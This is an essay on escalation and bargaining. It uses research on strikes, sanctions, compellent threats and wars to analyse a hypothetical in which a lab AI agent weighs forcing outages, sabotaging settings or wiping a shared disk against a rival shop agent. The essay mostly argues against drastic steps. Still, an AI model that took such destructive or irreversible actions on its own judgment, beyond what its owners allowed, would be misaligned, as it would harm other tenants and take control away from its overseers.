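In a two-person Stag Hunt, both hunters can make sacrifices without conflict because each sacrifice signals the same outcome. A hunter who makes the low effort is sure of 1 point, and both get 2 if both make the high effort. If one hunter burns 0.1 points and then makes the low effort, she gets 0.9, which is less than she could have had for certain. Her sacrifice therefore shows that she will try for the stag.

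These signals are hard for an observer to interpret correctly. Ben might just conclude that Ana is careless with money. Step 3 is even weaker, because he has to infer a meaning from something she didn't do. Similarly, a lab agent that deletes some of its own results before bargaining may just look broken. But a sacrifice harms only the side that makes it, so the other side has nothing to retaliate for even if it misses the point.

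### Why would two well-informed sides have a strike?

A strike is a breakdown that usually ends in a new contract. Strikes are puzzling because both sides could save money by signing that contract before the strike. The British economist John Hicks concluded in 1932 that most strikes came from faulty negotiation.

In 1991 Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer showed that a strike could happen even if both sides were rational and knew everything that mattered about each other. In their model the union repeatedly decides whether to strike or keep working at the old wage. The firm bases its offer on which choice it expects the union to make.

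Suppose a firm's workers produce output worth 100 a day under a contract of 100 days. The old wage bill is 40 a day, and both sides get nothing during a strike. If the firm expects the union to keep working, it has no reason to offer more than 40. If it expects a strike after every refusal, the two sides settle at about 50. Both outcomes are possible equilibria, and the union's fear of ending up at 40 and the firm's fear of ending up at 50 can sustain a third, in which the union strikes for a week and they then settle at 45.

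- The union gets 93 × 45 = 4,185 from the strike and settlement, compared with 4,000 at the old wage.
- The firm gets 93 × 55 = 5,115, compared with 5,000 if it has to pay 50 from the start.

Both would be better off agreeing on 45 on the first day. But if the union proposes that, the firm takes it as proof that the union won't strike and refuses to go above 40. If the firm proposes it, the union takes it as proof of fear and demands 50. So both wait out the week. The renegotiation objection applies too, since two sides that understand the trap this well might agree to ignore it.

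### What a strike can reveal

A more common explanation is that the firm knows something the union doesn't. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) models a union that can't tell how much its members' work is worth to the firm. The firm can say that times are hard, but a rich firm would say so too. A dispute tests the claim because a firm that profits a lot from the workforce also loses a lot while production suffers, so it accepts a high wage at once. A less profitable firm is willing to wait, which makes its claim believable.

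The union can run this test without striking. In the United States, its members can usually keep working on the old terms after their contract expires, while the two sides negotiate. Cramton and Tracy call this a holdout. It still harms the firm somewhat, because workers may slow things down by following every rule to the letter, and customers may stay away in case a strike begins. The table covers 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers.

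| Outcome | Share of negotiations | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout without a strike | 47% | 32 days |
| Strike | 10% | 27 days |
| Any dispute | 57% | 37 days |

Most unions in a dispute therefore chose the milder option, and Cramton and Tracy's model suggests they learned just as much from it. Even if a strike costs 100 times as much as a holdout, the firm reveals its position equally fast in either. A higher daily cost makes waiting more expensive for the firm, but it also makes the wage fall faster as the firm waits, and the two effects cancel out. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that workers receive exactly what the firm pays out during the dispute.

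What the union gains from a strike is a better bargaining position, at the price of a bigger loss for both sides. It should strike only if the old wage is low enough. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, chose values for the model that roughly match the American averages. On a scale where the workforce is worth 1 to the average firm, strikers can earn 0.35 elsewhere. A strike cuts production by 25% and a holdout cuts it by 4%. The model's formula then puts the highest old wage at which the union will strike at about:

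0.35 + (0.25 − 0.04) × 0.48 = 0.45

The 0.48 is roughly the chance that the firm accepts the union's opening demand, multiplied by what the workforce is worth to the least profitable firm that would accept. If old wages range evenly from 0.43 to 0.53, about a fifth of unions prefer to threaten a strike. Around half of those have to carry it out, which gives the observed strike rate of 10%.

The model was fitted to the averages it matches, so Cramton and Tracy also tested its predictions on 1,212 individual negotiations. Two predictions held before 1982. Where real wages had grown about 7 percentage points more under the old contract, a dispute was about 7 points less likely to become a strike. Disputes were also more common at firms with less predictable share prices, whose finances should be the hardest for a union to judge. After 1981 both patterns vanished, and the estimated effect of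 wage growth changed sign. Another prediction failed across the whole period. Strikers should find other work more easily in states where employment is growing faster, so unions in dispute there should be more likely to strike, but they were less likely to.

Evidence from other studies is just as mixed. Card's *Strikes and Wages* (1990) found that higher unemployment made strikes less likely but had little to do with how long they lasted. If a strike gradually reveals that a firm is poor, the settlement should fall as the strike goes on. Research on American contracts found that settlements fell by about 3% for every 100 days of a strike, but Card found no such fall in Canada.

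The change after 1981, when the American air traffic controllers' union collapsed after a strike, may have come from employers' greater readiness to replace strikers permanently. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* reports that unions struck less when the risk of replacement was higher, and estimates that a ban on replacements would have raised the share of negotiations with a strike by 3 percentage points between 1982 and 1989. Workers who lose their jobs for good don't benefit from the contract that follows. Similarly, a laboratory that takes the server offline to get a better split should first check whether the shop could rent another server.

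The timing of the harm also affects how soon the parties settle. In *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, Cramton and Tracy (1994) consider disputes that become more costly later, for instance when a firm's stock of finished goods runs out. These disputes last longer and settle more slowly at first, and the wage depends mainly on the later costs. An outage that does little harm in its first few days may therefore lead to several days of waiting before serious bargaining starts.

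### Getting out of a coordination trap without a breakdown

The best experiments on escaping a bad pattern used money and involved no deliberate harm. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), groups of four students played the employees of a firm. In each of 30 rounds, each student chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. A student earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they worked, plus a bonus for each hour worked by the group member who worked least.

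The bonus was 6 at first. If all four students worked 40 hours, each got 240 points, and if none worked, each got 200. But a student who worked 40 hours while another worked none got 0. Moving from 0 to 10 hours raised a student's expected points only if each of the other three was at least about 94% likely to do the same. Brandts and Cooper (2004), an earlier draft with the same title, reports that after ten rounds 45 of the 58 firms had a member working no hours.

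The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the firms. By round 20 the lowest effort had risen in 33 of them. In the other ten firms, they only paused the game and announced the same bonus again. Average effort jumped from 9 hours to 16 in the next round, but the lowest effort didn't improve, and within five rounds the average was back where it had started. So the students responded to a fresh start, but too weakly to change the pattern.

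Larger bonuses did no better than small ones. Of the firms that had been stuck at 0, 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10 had all four members working 40 hours by round 20, compared with 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14. Brandts and Cooper think the increase in the bonus worked mainly as a signal to raise their effort together, which all the members received and knew the others had received. The firm's lowest effort by round 20 also varied with the number of members who responded strongly, averaging about 16 hours if just one immediately raised their effort by 20 hours or more and 30 hours if all four did.

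In ten firms, the experimenters raised the bonus from 6 to 14 and then cut it back to 6. Eight of the firms had climbed above 0 by the time of the cut, and four of those kept or recovered the level they had reached. The groups of 14 to 16 students did far worse after their rounds of free effort. The firms were smaller than those groups, and each member could see everyone's hours, not only the lowest. Brandts and Cooper report from a related experiment that recovery is much less likely when members see only the lowest figure.

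Software agents may not respond to such a signal as people do. Brandts and Cooper simulated players that learned mostly from past payoffs, including some that looked one round ahead. Their effort rose a little when the bonus went up, but most of the gain disappeared in the next round. The human students kept raising their effort, apparently because they realised what the others were trying to do. An agent that adjusts only to its recent results might need a larger or longer change, or an explicit message.

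Messages may help more than bonuses. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), managers could raise employees' bonuses and send them messages, and the messages mattered more. None of these experiments compared a bonus with a deliberate breakdown, so they can't rule out that a breakdown would also have worked. But they show that groups can leave a bad pattern without a deliberate breakdown, even after many rounds of failure.

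### When is a breakdown more than damage?

If the lab agent only restores the settings file and forces a restart, each agent will still want 40 gigabytes and have no new reason to accept less. The swapping will probably resume within the hour, after an outage that cost both owners money.

The lab agent could improve the plan by writing an even split into the restored file and telling the shop agent when the server will be back, so that both know where to start. They would also need a reason to keep to that split, because either could still gain for a day by taking 40 gigabytes. A rule that whoever takes too much today gives up the same amount tomorrow would give them that reason, as long as the contract has time left to run. The disk also has to survive the breakdown. Some computing systems meet this condition by automatically undoing one of two blocked tasks and restarting it.

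Once the lab agent has a proposed split and a rule, it may not need to force a restart, because it can send both in a message while the server is running. An outage is useful only if the message fails, for example because the shop agent doubts that the laboratory needs the memory or reacts only to its own losses. Even then, the holdouts are a reason to try a mild disruption before a severe one. The lab agent could slow both programs for an afternoon and see whether the shop agent changes its offer.

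## When is the status quo worth preserving?

Even a mild disruption can end badly, so the lab agent first has to decide whether the present arrangement is bad enough to justify the risk. Escalating may lead to the settlement the agent wants or to a breakdown, but people who are fed up with a pattern tend to compare it only with the settlement they want.

### The break-even rule

*S* is the value of the status quo, *R* is the value of a settlement and *B* is the value of a breakdown. Escalating may also directly lose some value *c*, for example through staff time or a short outage. The points on the server have mostly covered a single day so far, but here they cover all the time left on the contract, because an escalation can change all of it.

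An escalation can lead to a settlement, lead to a breakdown or leave things as they were. On average it is worth:

P(settlement) × *R* + P(breakdown) × *B* + P(no change) × *S* − *c*

An agent that does nothing new gets *S*. The three probabilities add up to 1, so escalating is better only if:

P(settlement) × (*R* − *S*) > P(breakdown) × (*S* − *B*) + *c*

Suppose the status quo is worth 2 to the laboratory, an even split 6 and a wiped disk −10, and the step itself costs nothing. A settlement would gain the laboratory 4 points and a breakdown would lose it 12. A settlement therefore has to be more than three times as likely as a breakdown, which makes the break-even odds 3 to 1. If one of the two must happen, the laboratory needs a settlement chance above 75%. (Its critical risk, by the formula from brinkmanship, is the other 25%.)

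The answer depends heavily on *S*. The laboratory may have forgotten that it gets the whole server to itself at night, in which case the status quo is worth 4. Or the shop may be growing, in which case the laboratory's share will shrink and the status quo is worth only 1.

| Value of the status quo | Gain from a settlement | Loss from a breakdown | Break-even odds | Settlement chance needed if one must happen |
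|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 2.2 to 1 | 68.75% |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 to 1 | 62.5% |

A pattern can be unfair, irritating and worth a third of what a settlement would bring, and still be worth keeping. Even if the laboratory got nothing from the server, it would need a settlement chance of more than 62.5% to justify escalating, because a wiped disk is so much worse than nothing. Where a breakdown is barely worse than the status quo, a very small chance of settlement is enough. The prisoner who fixes a dial at 30 risks 0.3 degrees a round to gain 69, and needs a chance of only about 0.4%.

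If taking a step doesn't itself lose the laboratory any points, the chance that nothing happens doesn't affect whether the step is worth taking. A step with a 30% chance of a settlement and a 10% chance of a breakdown breaks even, and so does one with chances of 3% and 1%. A direct loss makes steps that probably won't change anything a worse choice. Suppose each step loses 0.1 points. With chances of 45% and 10%, the laboratory gains 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 points on average. With chances of 4.5% and 1%, it loses 0.04 points on average, although the ratio of the two chances is the same.

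### What belongs in each number?

Suppose the lab agent is considering a step with a 60% chance of a settlement, a 10% chance of a wiped disk and a 30% chance of changing nothing. With the original values, the expected gain is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and the expected loss is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points, so escalating appears to have a net benefit of 1.2 points. Several corrections can change this result.

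The value of *S* has to reflect what will happen if the status quo is left alone. Baldwin makes this point about economic sanctions in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, observing that governments deciding whether to impose them should consider what would happen otherwise, rather than how things stand on the day they decide. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States held back part of its grain exports. It had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons in 1980, so doing nothing about grain, as critics preferred, would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record.

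Nor is the status quo the only thing to compare an escalation with. A polite written request that had a 40% chance of success and risked nothing would be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 to the laboratory. The escalation is worth 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. The request is better even though it is less likely to work, and Baldwin makes the same point about sanctions and war. If the shop has already ignored such requests, the best alternative may be a small server of the laboratory's own, worth 3 after rent. That 3 then replaces *S* throughout. (The −10 for a wiped disk already allows for moving there afterwards.)

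Harm to outsiders belongs in *B*. Suppose a school keeps its records on the same disk and would lose 4 points if they vanished. A breakdown is then worth −14. Any losses outsiders suffer before a breakdown belong in *c*. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, notes that even unpopular rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters from sanctions by shifting the burden onto opponents or groups without political rights. Whether the laboratory should also count the shop's losses is a moral question, though anyone with authority over both would count them.

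Reputation can affect every part of the calculation. If the lab agent threatens and then backs down, the shop agent will take its next threat less seriously, so even "no change" leaves the laboratory worse off, say by 1 point. A success may discourage other tenants from grabbing memory, or make them refuse to share a server with the laboratory. The shop has a reputation too. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that a state that gives in to a demand for change invites further demands. A shop agent that thinks this way may refuse a demand it could easily meet, which makes a settlement less likely.

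The last correction is for irreversibility. A wiped disk is worth −10 mainly because nobody can recover the files. If the laboratory keeps a copy elsewhere, its own payoff might rise to −2.

| After adding | Expected gain | Expected loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | +1.2 |
| A small server worth 3 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 | +0.5 |
| The school's loss of 4 | 1.8 | 0.1 × 17 = 1.7 | +0.1 |
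| A reputation loss of 1 if nothing changes | 1.8 | 1.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.0 | −0.2 |
| A copy of the laboratory's files | 1.8 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | +0.6 |

Three ordinary corrections, none of them large, turn a good gamble into a bad one, and a backup makes it good again. The sum still includes the school's 4 points, so the laboratory would do even better to copy the school's records too.

Irreversible harm also destroys opportunities that an agent may not have counted. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company running the server will add memory next month, which would make the arrangement worth 7. The status quo is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 rather than 2. If the laboratory wipes the disk today, it loses that chance for good, whereas waiting usually leaves it free to escalate next week.

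### How much is it worth to find out first?

Suppose the original values apply and escalating must end in either a settlement or a breakdown. The lab agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the shop agent would settle and a 30% chance that it would hold on until the disk is gone. The expected value of escalating is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1.2. The laboratory gets 2 by leaving things alone, so it should not escalate.

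Now suppose the lab agent can find out for certain which kind it faces, at a cost of *k*. It escalates if the shop agent would settle and otherwise keeps the status quo. That is worth:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 − *k* = 4.8 − *k*

The test is worth running if it uses up less than 2.8 points, which is more than the whole status quo is worth. It lets the agent avoid the −10 outcome while keeping the chance of gaining 6.

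Testing is most valuable when the agent's estimate is close to the break-even point. When the chance of settlement is 75%, a perfect test is worth 3 points. At 95% it is worth only 0.6, because the agent would escalate anyway and rarely regret it. At 10% it is worth 0.4, because the answer will almost always be to leave things alone.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test identifies either kind of shop agent correctly 90% of the time, having and using it is worth 4.16 − *k*. At 70% accuracy, the figure is 2.88 − *k*. Below 56.25%, the test is useless even if it is free, because a favourable result would still leave the chance of a settlement under 75%, and the lab agent would do the same thing whatever the result.

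The lab agent can't run this test just by asking, because a shop agent that wants to keep its memory has an incentive to claim that it will never back down. The website's memory logs are harder to fake, and if they show that it rarely needs more than 30 gigabytes, the shop would lose little from an even split. The lab agent could also hold firm for ten minutes at a quiet hour and see what happens. American unions ran a similar test on a larger scale when they kept working under an expired contract instead of striking.

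Such a test can provoke a fight, or warn the shop agent to lock the file before anything serious happens. Those risks are part of *k*. Testing by making concessions can be especially damaging. In the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany, hoping to learn what would satisfy Hitler. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how, after Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. But Powell also gives Czechoslovakia as an example of an issue that affects future bargaining power, so Britain had given up some of its own bargaining position to learn this.

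### Is it now or never?

The usual reply to "find out first" is that there isn't time. Powell makes this argument most carefully, building on work by the political scientist James Fearon. Both start by asking why the two sides don't settle before the damage is done, the same puzzle that strikes raise.

Suppose two states dispute a territory. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the territory to that state. If its rival concedes 48%, the rival keeps 52%, whereas fighting would get it 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% on average. The 20% difference is the value the war would have destroyed. When both sides know all this, the rival should always prefer to concede.

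This can fail when power is shifting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the states would win 70% of the time this year but only 30% from next year on, and that both care about the next ten years. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 years' worth of the territory. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole territory this year, worth 1. After that, the rival can hold it to what fighting would then be worth, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year. The total from waiting is 1 + 9 × 0.24 = 3.16, so the declining state fights.

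Both states would do better with a lasting 60–40 split, which would give the declining state 6 instead of 5.6 and the rising one 4 instead of 2.4. But the rising state can't bind itself to keep the bargain next year, when fighting would bring it an expected 0.56 a year instead of 0.4. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts like this lie behind preventive wars, surprise attacks where striking first brings a big advantage, and wars over things that will affect later bargaining. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 65%, it would have no reason to fight, because waiting would bring it 1 + 9 × 0.52 = 5.68 instead of 5.6.

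This logic is sound, and a version of it applies to the server. If the shop is due to receive sole control of the settings next month, the laboratory is right to lower *S*. But lowering it from 2 to 1 only reduces the chance of settlement needed to justify escalating from 75% to 68.75%. At a 70% chance, escalating is now worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 1. A perfect test would be worth 4.5 − *k*, so the laboratory should still test first if it has even a few days.

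The laboratory also has a remedy that the declining state lacks, since states have no authority above them to enforce a bargain. The company that runs the machine could write an even split into both the shop's and the laboratory's contracts before it hands over control. An agent that wants to act before it loses power should therefore check that the shift is real and that the other side has no way to bind itself.

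Powell describes a separate reason to fight. A state may prefer war if maintaining the armies it needs to deter an attack, year after year, would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Likewise, the lab agent may use half a point's worth of computing time checking the settings file every minute, which it should subtract from *S*. But if it would have to keep checking after a settlement, it should subtract the same amount from *R*, which removes much of the argument for acting.

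### Does more pain bring a settlement closer?

The political scientist William Zartman argued that parties to a conflict become ready to negotiate when they reach a mutually hurting stalemate. Both are suffering, neither expects to win by escalating, and both can see a possible way out. People sometimes conclude that a stalemate that doesn't hurt enough should be made to hurt more.

In the break-even rule, a hurting stalemate means a low *S* for both sides. If the lab agent ruins the status quo until it is worth −2, the settlement chance needed to justify escalating falls from 75% to 50%. With a 60% chance of settlement, escalating is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−10) = −0.4, which is better than −2, so the rule now favours it. But the status quo was worth 2 before the lab agent ruined it, so escalating looks better only because the agent made the alternative worse.

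The extra pain could still be worth inflicting if it made the shop agent much more likely to settle, but the record of civil wars is not encouraging. Powell notes that of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. He quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve. These wars continued despite great suffering, often when neither side had much left to learn. If what's missing is a settlement that each side can trust the other to keep, more suffering won't produce one.

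Zartman's theory also includes the way out, which people who favor the drastic reading tend to forget. When both agents on the server are already holding and getting −5 a day, the stalemate hurts enough. They lack a proposal, and the lab agent can send one without harming anyone further.

### Gambling when behind

Agents that are losing have a different reason to favor escalation. In American football, a "Hail Mary" is a long, desperate pass that a team throws when it is behind and almost out of time. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a similar contest, such as a race to invent something. Two rivals spend resources to stay in the race, and either can drop out. At every moment, each chooses between a safe method that makes steady progress and a risky one that may bring a jump forward or a setback. Whoever is ahead may succeed at any moment and take the whole prize.

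Until it gives up, the follower always chooses the risky method, no matter how poor that method's average return is. Suppose it is 3 steps behind, and a gamble has a 10% chance of moving it forward 4 steps and a 90% chance of moving it back 2. On average, the gamble loses 1.4 steps. But if the race is about to end, the follower gets nothing whether it loses by 3 steps or by 5, so only the 10% chance of winning matters.

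The leader in the model mostly plays safe. But if the risky method is slightly better on average than the safe one, though not by enough to justify its risk normally, the leader gambles when the follower is close to dropping out, because one more jump could end the contest. Similarly, if the shop agent thinks the laboratory is about to cancel its contract, it may become more aggressive just when the laboratory expects it to relax.

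The follower's reasoning is correct in the contest but wrong in situations where falling further behind matters. On the server, the status quo is worth 2 and a wiped disk −10, so losing badly is 12 points worse than losing.

An agent can understand the facts and still make this mistake if its score leaves out something its owner cares about. Suppose the laboratory judges its agent only on whether the analysis finishes by Friday. The analysis will miss that deadline at the current speed or if the disk dies, so both outcomes score zero. By the agent's score, any chance of a settlement, however small, justifies any risk to the disk, whereas the laboratory needs a 75% chance. Before trusting an agent's case for a desperate measure, an owner should find out what the agent stands to lose if the measure fails.

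### Misjudging the status quo

The break-even rule works only if *S* is estimated accurately, and people both overestimate and underestimate it. Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it already exists. If familiarity leads the laboratory to value a pattern at 4 when it is worth 2, it will demand an 87.5% chance of a settlement when 75% would do, and will put up with years of bad bargains while it waits for better odds.

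The laboratory can check its preference for the status quo by reversing the choice. If the two sides already had an even split, would it accept the present pattern instead to avoid a negotiation? If it would refuse, it isn't attached to the present pattern on its merits. That alone doesn't justify escalating, because the risk of a breakdown is real however the question is framed.

Impatience has the opposite effect. Suppose the contract has four weeks left. The laboratory loses a point this week because the shop is holding a sale, then gains a point in each of the next three weeks, so the status quo is worth 2. An agent that looks only at this week values it at −1 and thinks a 56.25% chance of a settlement is enough. Writing down the value week by week takes a minute and would show the mistake. Software agents may be prone to it if they keep no record beyond their current task, since they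 see today's conflict but not the month without conflict before it.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

In all these examples, the chance of a settlement is given. Estimating that chance is the hardest part. One way is to look at how often similar attempts have worked, and the largest collections of such attempts involve states.

Sechser assembled 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the existing situation, and threatened military force if it refused. Political scientists call these compellent threats, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. The collection leaves out vague demands, threats against rebel groups, threats made during a war, and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted. It includes bluffs, because the targets couldn't be sure at the time that the threats were empty.

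The targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%.

| Cases | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger also made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
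| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger states do worse, which seems odd. Sechser's explanation is that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous for a target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. But the states in the table also chose whom to threaten. A weak state may issue a threat only when it has a special reason to expect success, while a strong one may do so even when success is less likely. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these cannot replace a fuller analysis, and mentions another study that found states with superior nuclear forces tend to win crises more often.

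Threats to preserve the status quo appear to work better than threats to change it. Sechser cites two studies of threats meant to protect a third country, which found success rates of 59% and 50%. The difference suggests that an agent will find it harder to get memory back than to keep it, though the three datasets differ in more than the type of threat.

Suppose the lab agent took 41.4% as its chance of a settlement. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 12, it should escalate only if the chance of a breakdown is below 13.8%. The agent can't work out that chance from the success rate, because the other 123 cases include partial compliance, threats that came to nothing and wars, and the rule treats these very differently. Full compliance is also not quite the same as a settlement, since the target may hate the result and try to reverse it.

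### Do sanctions work a third of the time, or hardly ever?

Researchers sometimes disagree about a success rate even when they study the same events. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 uses of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, about a third. Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only 5 as successes. In his view, direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the disputes, the target had made no demonstrable concession in 8, 6 were not really cases of economic sanctions, and 3 were impossible to classify.

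Elliott replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to the results, not whether they caused them. Pape (1998) defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap therefore comes from the two sides asking different questions. Pape's question is closer to the right one for somebody deciding whether to rely on sanctions alone, but somebody who is also prepared to use force may care more about Elliott's. In the laboratory's case, a success rate of about a third would justify a breakdown risk of up to 11 or 12%, while five successes in 115 would justify a risk of up to about 1.4%.

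Both counts may also miss the most successful cases. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argues that a country which would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it hears the threat, so the sanctions governments impose mostly fall on stubborn targets. His analysis of sanctions over economic and regulatory disputes strongly supported this. It implies that success becomes less likely once a threat has failed, so an agent whose warning has gone unanswered shouldn't keep estimating its chances from the success rate for warnings.

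If governments impose sanctions mainly when they expect them to work, the record will also overstate how well sanctions would work in an average dispute. Baldwin thinks this effect is weaker than critics suppose, because a government may reasonably choose sanctions with poor prospects when every alternative is worse. He adds that studies that leave out routine trade disputes exclude the cases where sanctions are most likely to succeed. These selection biases may cancel out, but we cannot assume that they do.

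Sechser's collection avoids part of Drezner's problem because it counts threats that worked at once. But it can't include demands that leaders dropped because they expected a refusal, or concessions that nervous neighbours made before anyone threatened them. The 41.4% success rate therefore covers only threats that governments thought worth making. An agent that threatens with less thought will probably succeed less often.

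None of these figures measures the behaviour of software agents, so an agent on a shared server might do better to start from its own records. A small sample can overstate the success rate, though. If three of the last four escalations ended in a settlement, the observed rate is 75%, exactly the laboratory's break-even point. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which lowers the rate to four out of six, or 67%.

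Confidence in winning is, on its own, a poor guide to whether to escalate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. The two estimates added up to well over 100%, so at least one was too high. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and good reason to keep that intelligence secret. Two agents about to escalate against each other could likewise both feel sure of winning because one is hiding what it knows from the other.

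### Questions to answer before escalating

An agent, or the person responsible for it, can answer these questions in a few minutes. Writing the answers down before deciding makes it harder to adjust them later to fit the decision.

- **What happens if I do nothing new?** Estimate this over the whole remaining period, including the quiet hours and any improvement that is already on its way.
- **What else could I do?** If leaving, asking or waiting is worth more than the present pattern, compare the escalation with that instead.
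- **What exactly would a settlement look like, and why would the other side keep to it?** An agent that can't describe one has no basis for estimating *R*.
- **What is the worst plausible result, who would suffer it, and could anyone undo it?** Anything that nobody can restore needs a copy before the first step.
- **Does my own score fall when my owner's losses grow?** If it doesn't, somebody else should make the decision.
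- **Where did my probabilities come from?** Try the calculation again with the chance of a settlement 15 percentage points lower. If the answer changes, look for a test.
- **Why today?** Name the event that closes the window and its date. "Things keep getting worse" is a reason to lower *S*, and the lower figure may still be above the break-even point.
- **What would make me stop?** Fix the number of attempts and the signal that ends them, and make sure the other side can tell when it has done enough.

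## How does escalation start by mistake between interacting systems?

An agent can answer all these questions carefully and still be wrong about what is happening. Suppose the lab agent finds its share of the memory reduced to 24 gigabytes. The shop agent may have grabbed the rest, the server may have restored an old settings file after a power cut, or somebody at the shop may have typed the wrong number. A harsh response might suit the first case, but it would start a needless fight in the other two.

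Four mistakes can lead to a conflict that neither side wanted:

- An agent takes an accident, or another agent's conflicting instructions, for hostility.
- It misjudges how the other side will respond to a threat or a concession.
- It takes a limited step and loses control of how far the step goes.
- It acts at the same moment as the other side, so each sees an attack where it expected a reply.

### What does an alarm prove?

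Imagine that the lab agent runs a monitor that looks for sabotage by other tenants of the server company. One tenant in ten is hostile. The monitor raises an alarm for 90% of the hostile tenants, but also for 20% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 tenants:

- 100 are hostile, and 90 of them set off the alarm
- 900 are harmless, and 180 of them set off the alarm

That makes 270 alarms, of which 90 are correct. An alarm therefore means hostility only one time in three, even though the monitor catches nine saboteurs out of ten. Catching every saboteur would raise the share of correct alarms only to 36%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 67%.

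Whether a one-in-three chance that the tenant is hostile is high enough to act on depends on the action. If striking back at a hostile tenant gains the laboratory 4 points and striking a harmless one loses it 6, the agent needs to be at least 60% sure, so one alarm isn't enough. A second alarm from an independent monitor of the same quality would be enough. It would go off for 81 of the 90 hostile tenants and only 36 of the 180 harmless ones, so the chance of hostility would rise to 69%. Running the first monitor again may add nothing, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause another.

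An agent that overestimates how many of its neighbours are hostile will also read too much into an alarm. If it believes that half of all tenants are hostile, it will take the first alarm to mean an 82% chance of hostility. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, writes that Americans estimated Soviet intentions during the Cold War by combining an analysis of capabilities with worst-case scenarios. On a server where every agent has administrator rights, that method would make every agent look dangerous. In the conflict Anthropic staged between agents with incompatible orders, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose.

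Retaliation can also hide the mistake. Suppose the lab agent retaliates after all 270 alarms, and every tenant it strikes hits back. Its records will show 270 alarms and 270 hostile tenants, so the monitor will look perfect, even though 180 of those tenants became hostile only because the agent struck them.

### Rare errors and many exchanges

A false trigger can be very rare in any one exchange and still be likely in the long run. Suppose each of two systems has a 0.1% chance of wrongly detecting an attack each time they exchange messages. Over 1,000 exchanges there are 2,000 chances for an error, and the probability of at least one is:

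1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 86%

Two governments that exchange one message a week would take about 19 years to reach 1,000 exchanges, while two programs that exchange one every second would take less than 17 minutes. To keep the risk of any error over those 1,000 exchanges below 1%, each system's error rate would have to be at most about one in 200,000 per exchange.

A false trigger does the most harm when agents respond to it automatically, like the tit-for-tat agents that keep retaliating after a single clock error. If agents first run an independent check that wrongly confirms one false trigger in 100, the chance that they respond to at least one false trigger over the same 1,000 exchanges drops from 86% to about 2%.

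Commitment devices make this problem worse because the agent acts without checking whether an alarm is real. If the lab agent has committed to wiping the disk at its monitor's first alarm, there is a two-in-three chance that it will do so because of a false alarm.

### Spirals and failed deterrence

Once the lab agent suspects the shop agent, it has to decide whether to be firm or conciliatory. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways of getting this wrong in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

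In the spiral model, one side punishes the other, expecting it to behave better. The punishment frightens or angers the other side, which becomes more aggressive. The first side decides that the punishment was too mild and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession and expects better behaviour. The other side concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first side finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe it and goes too far.

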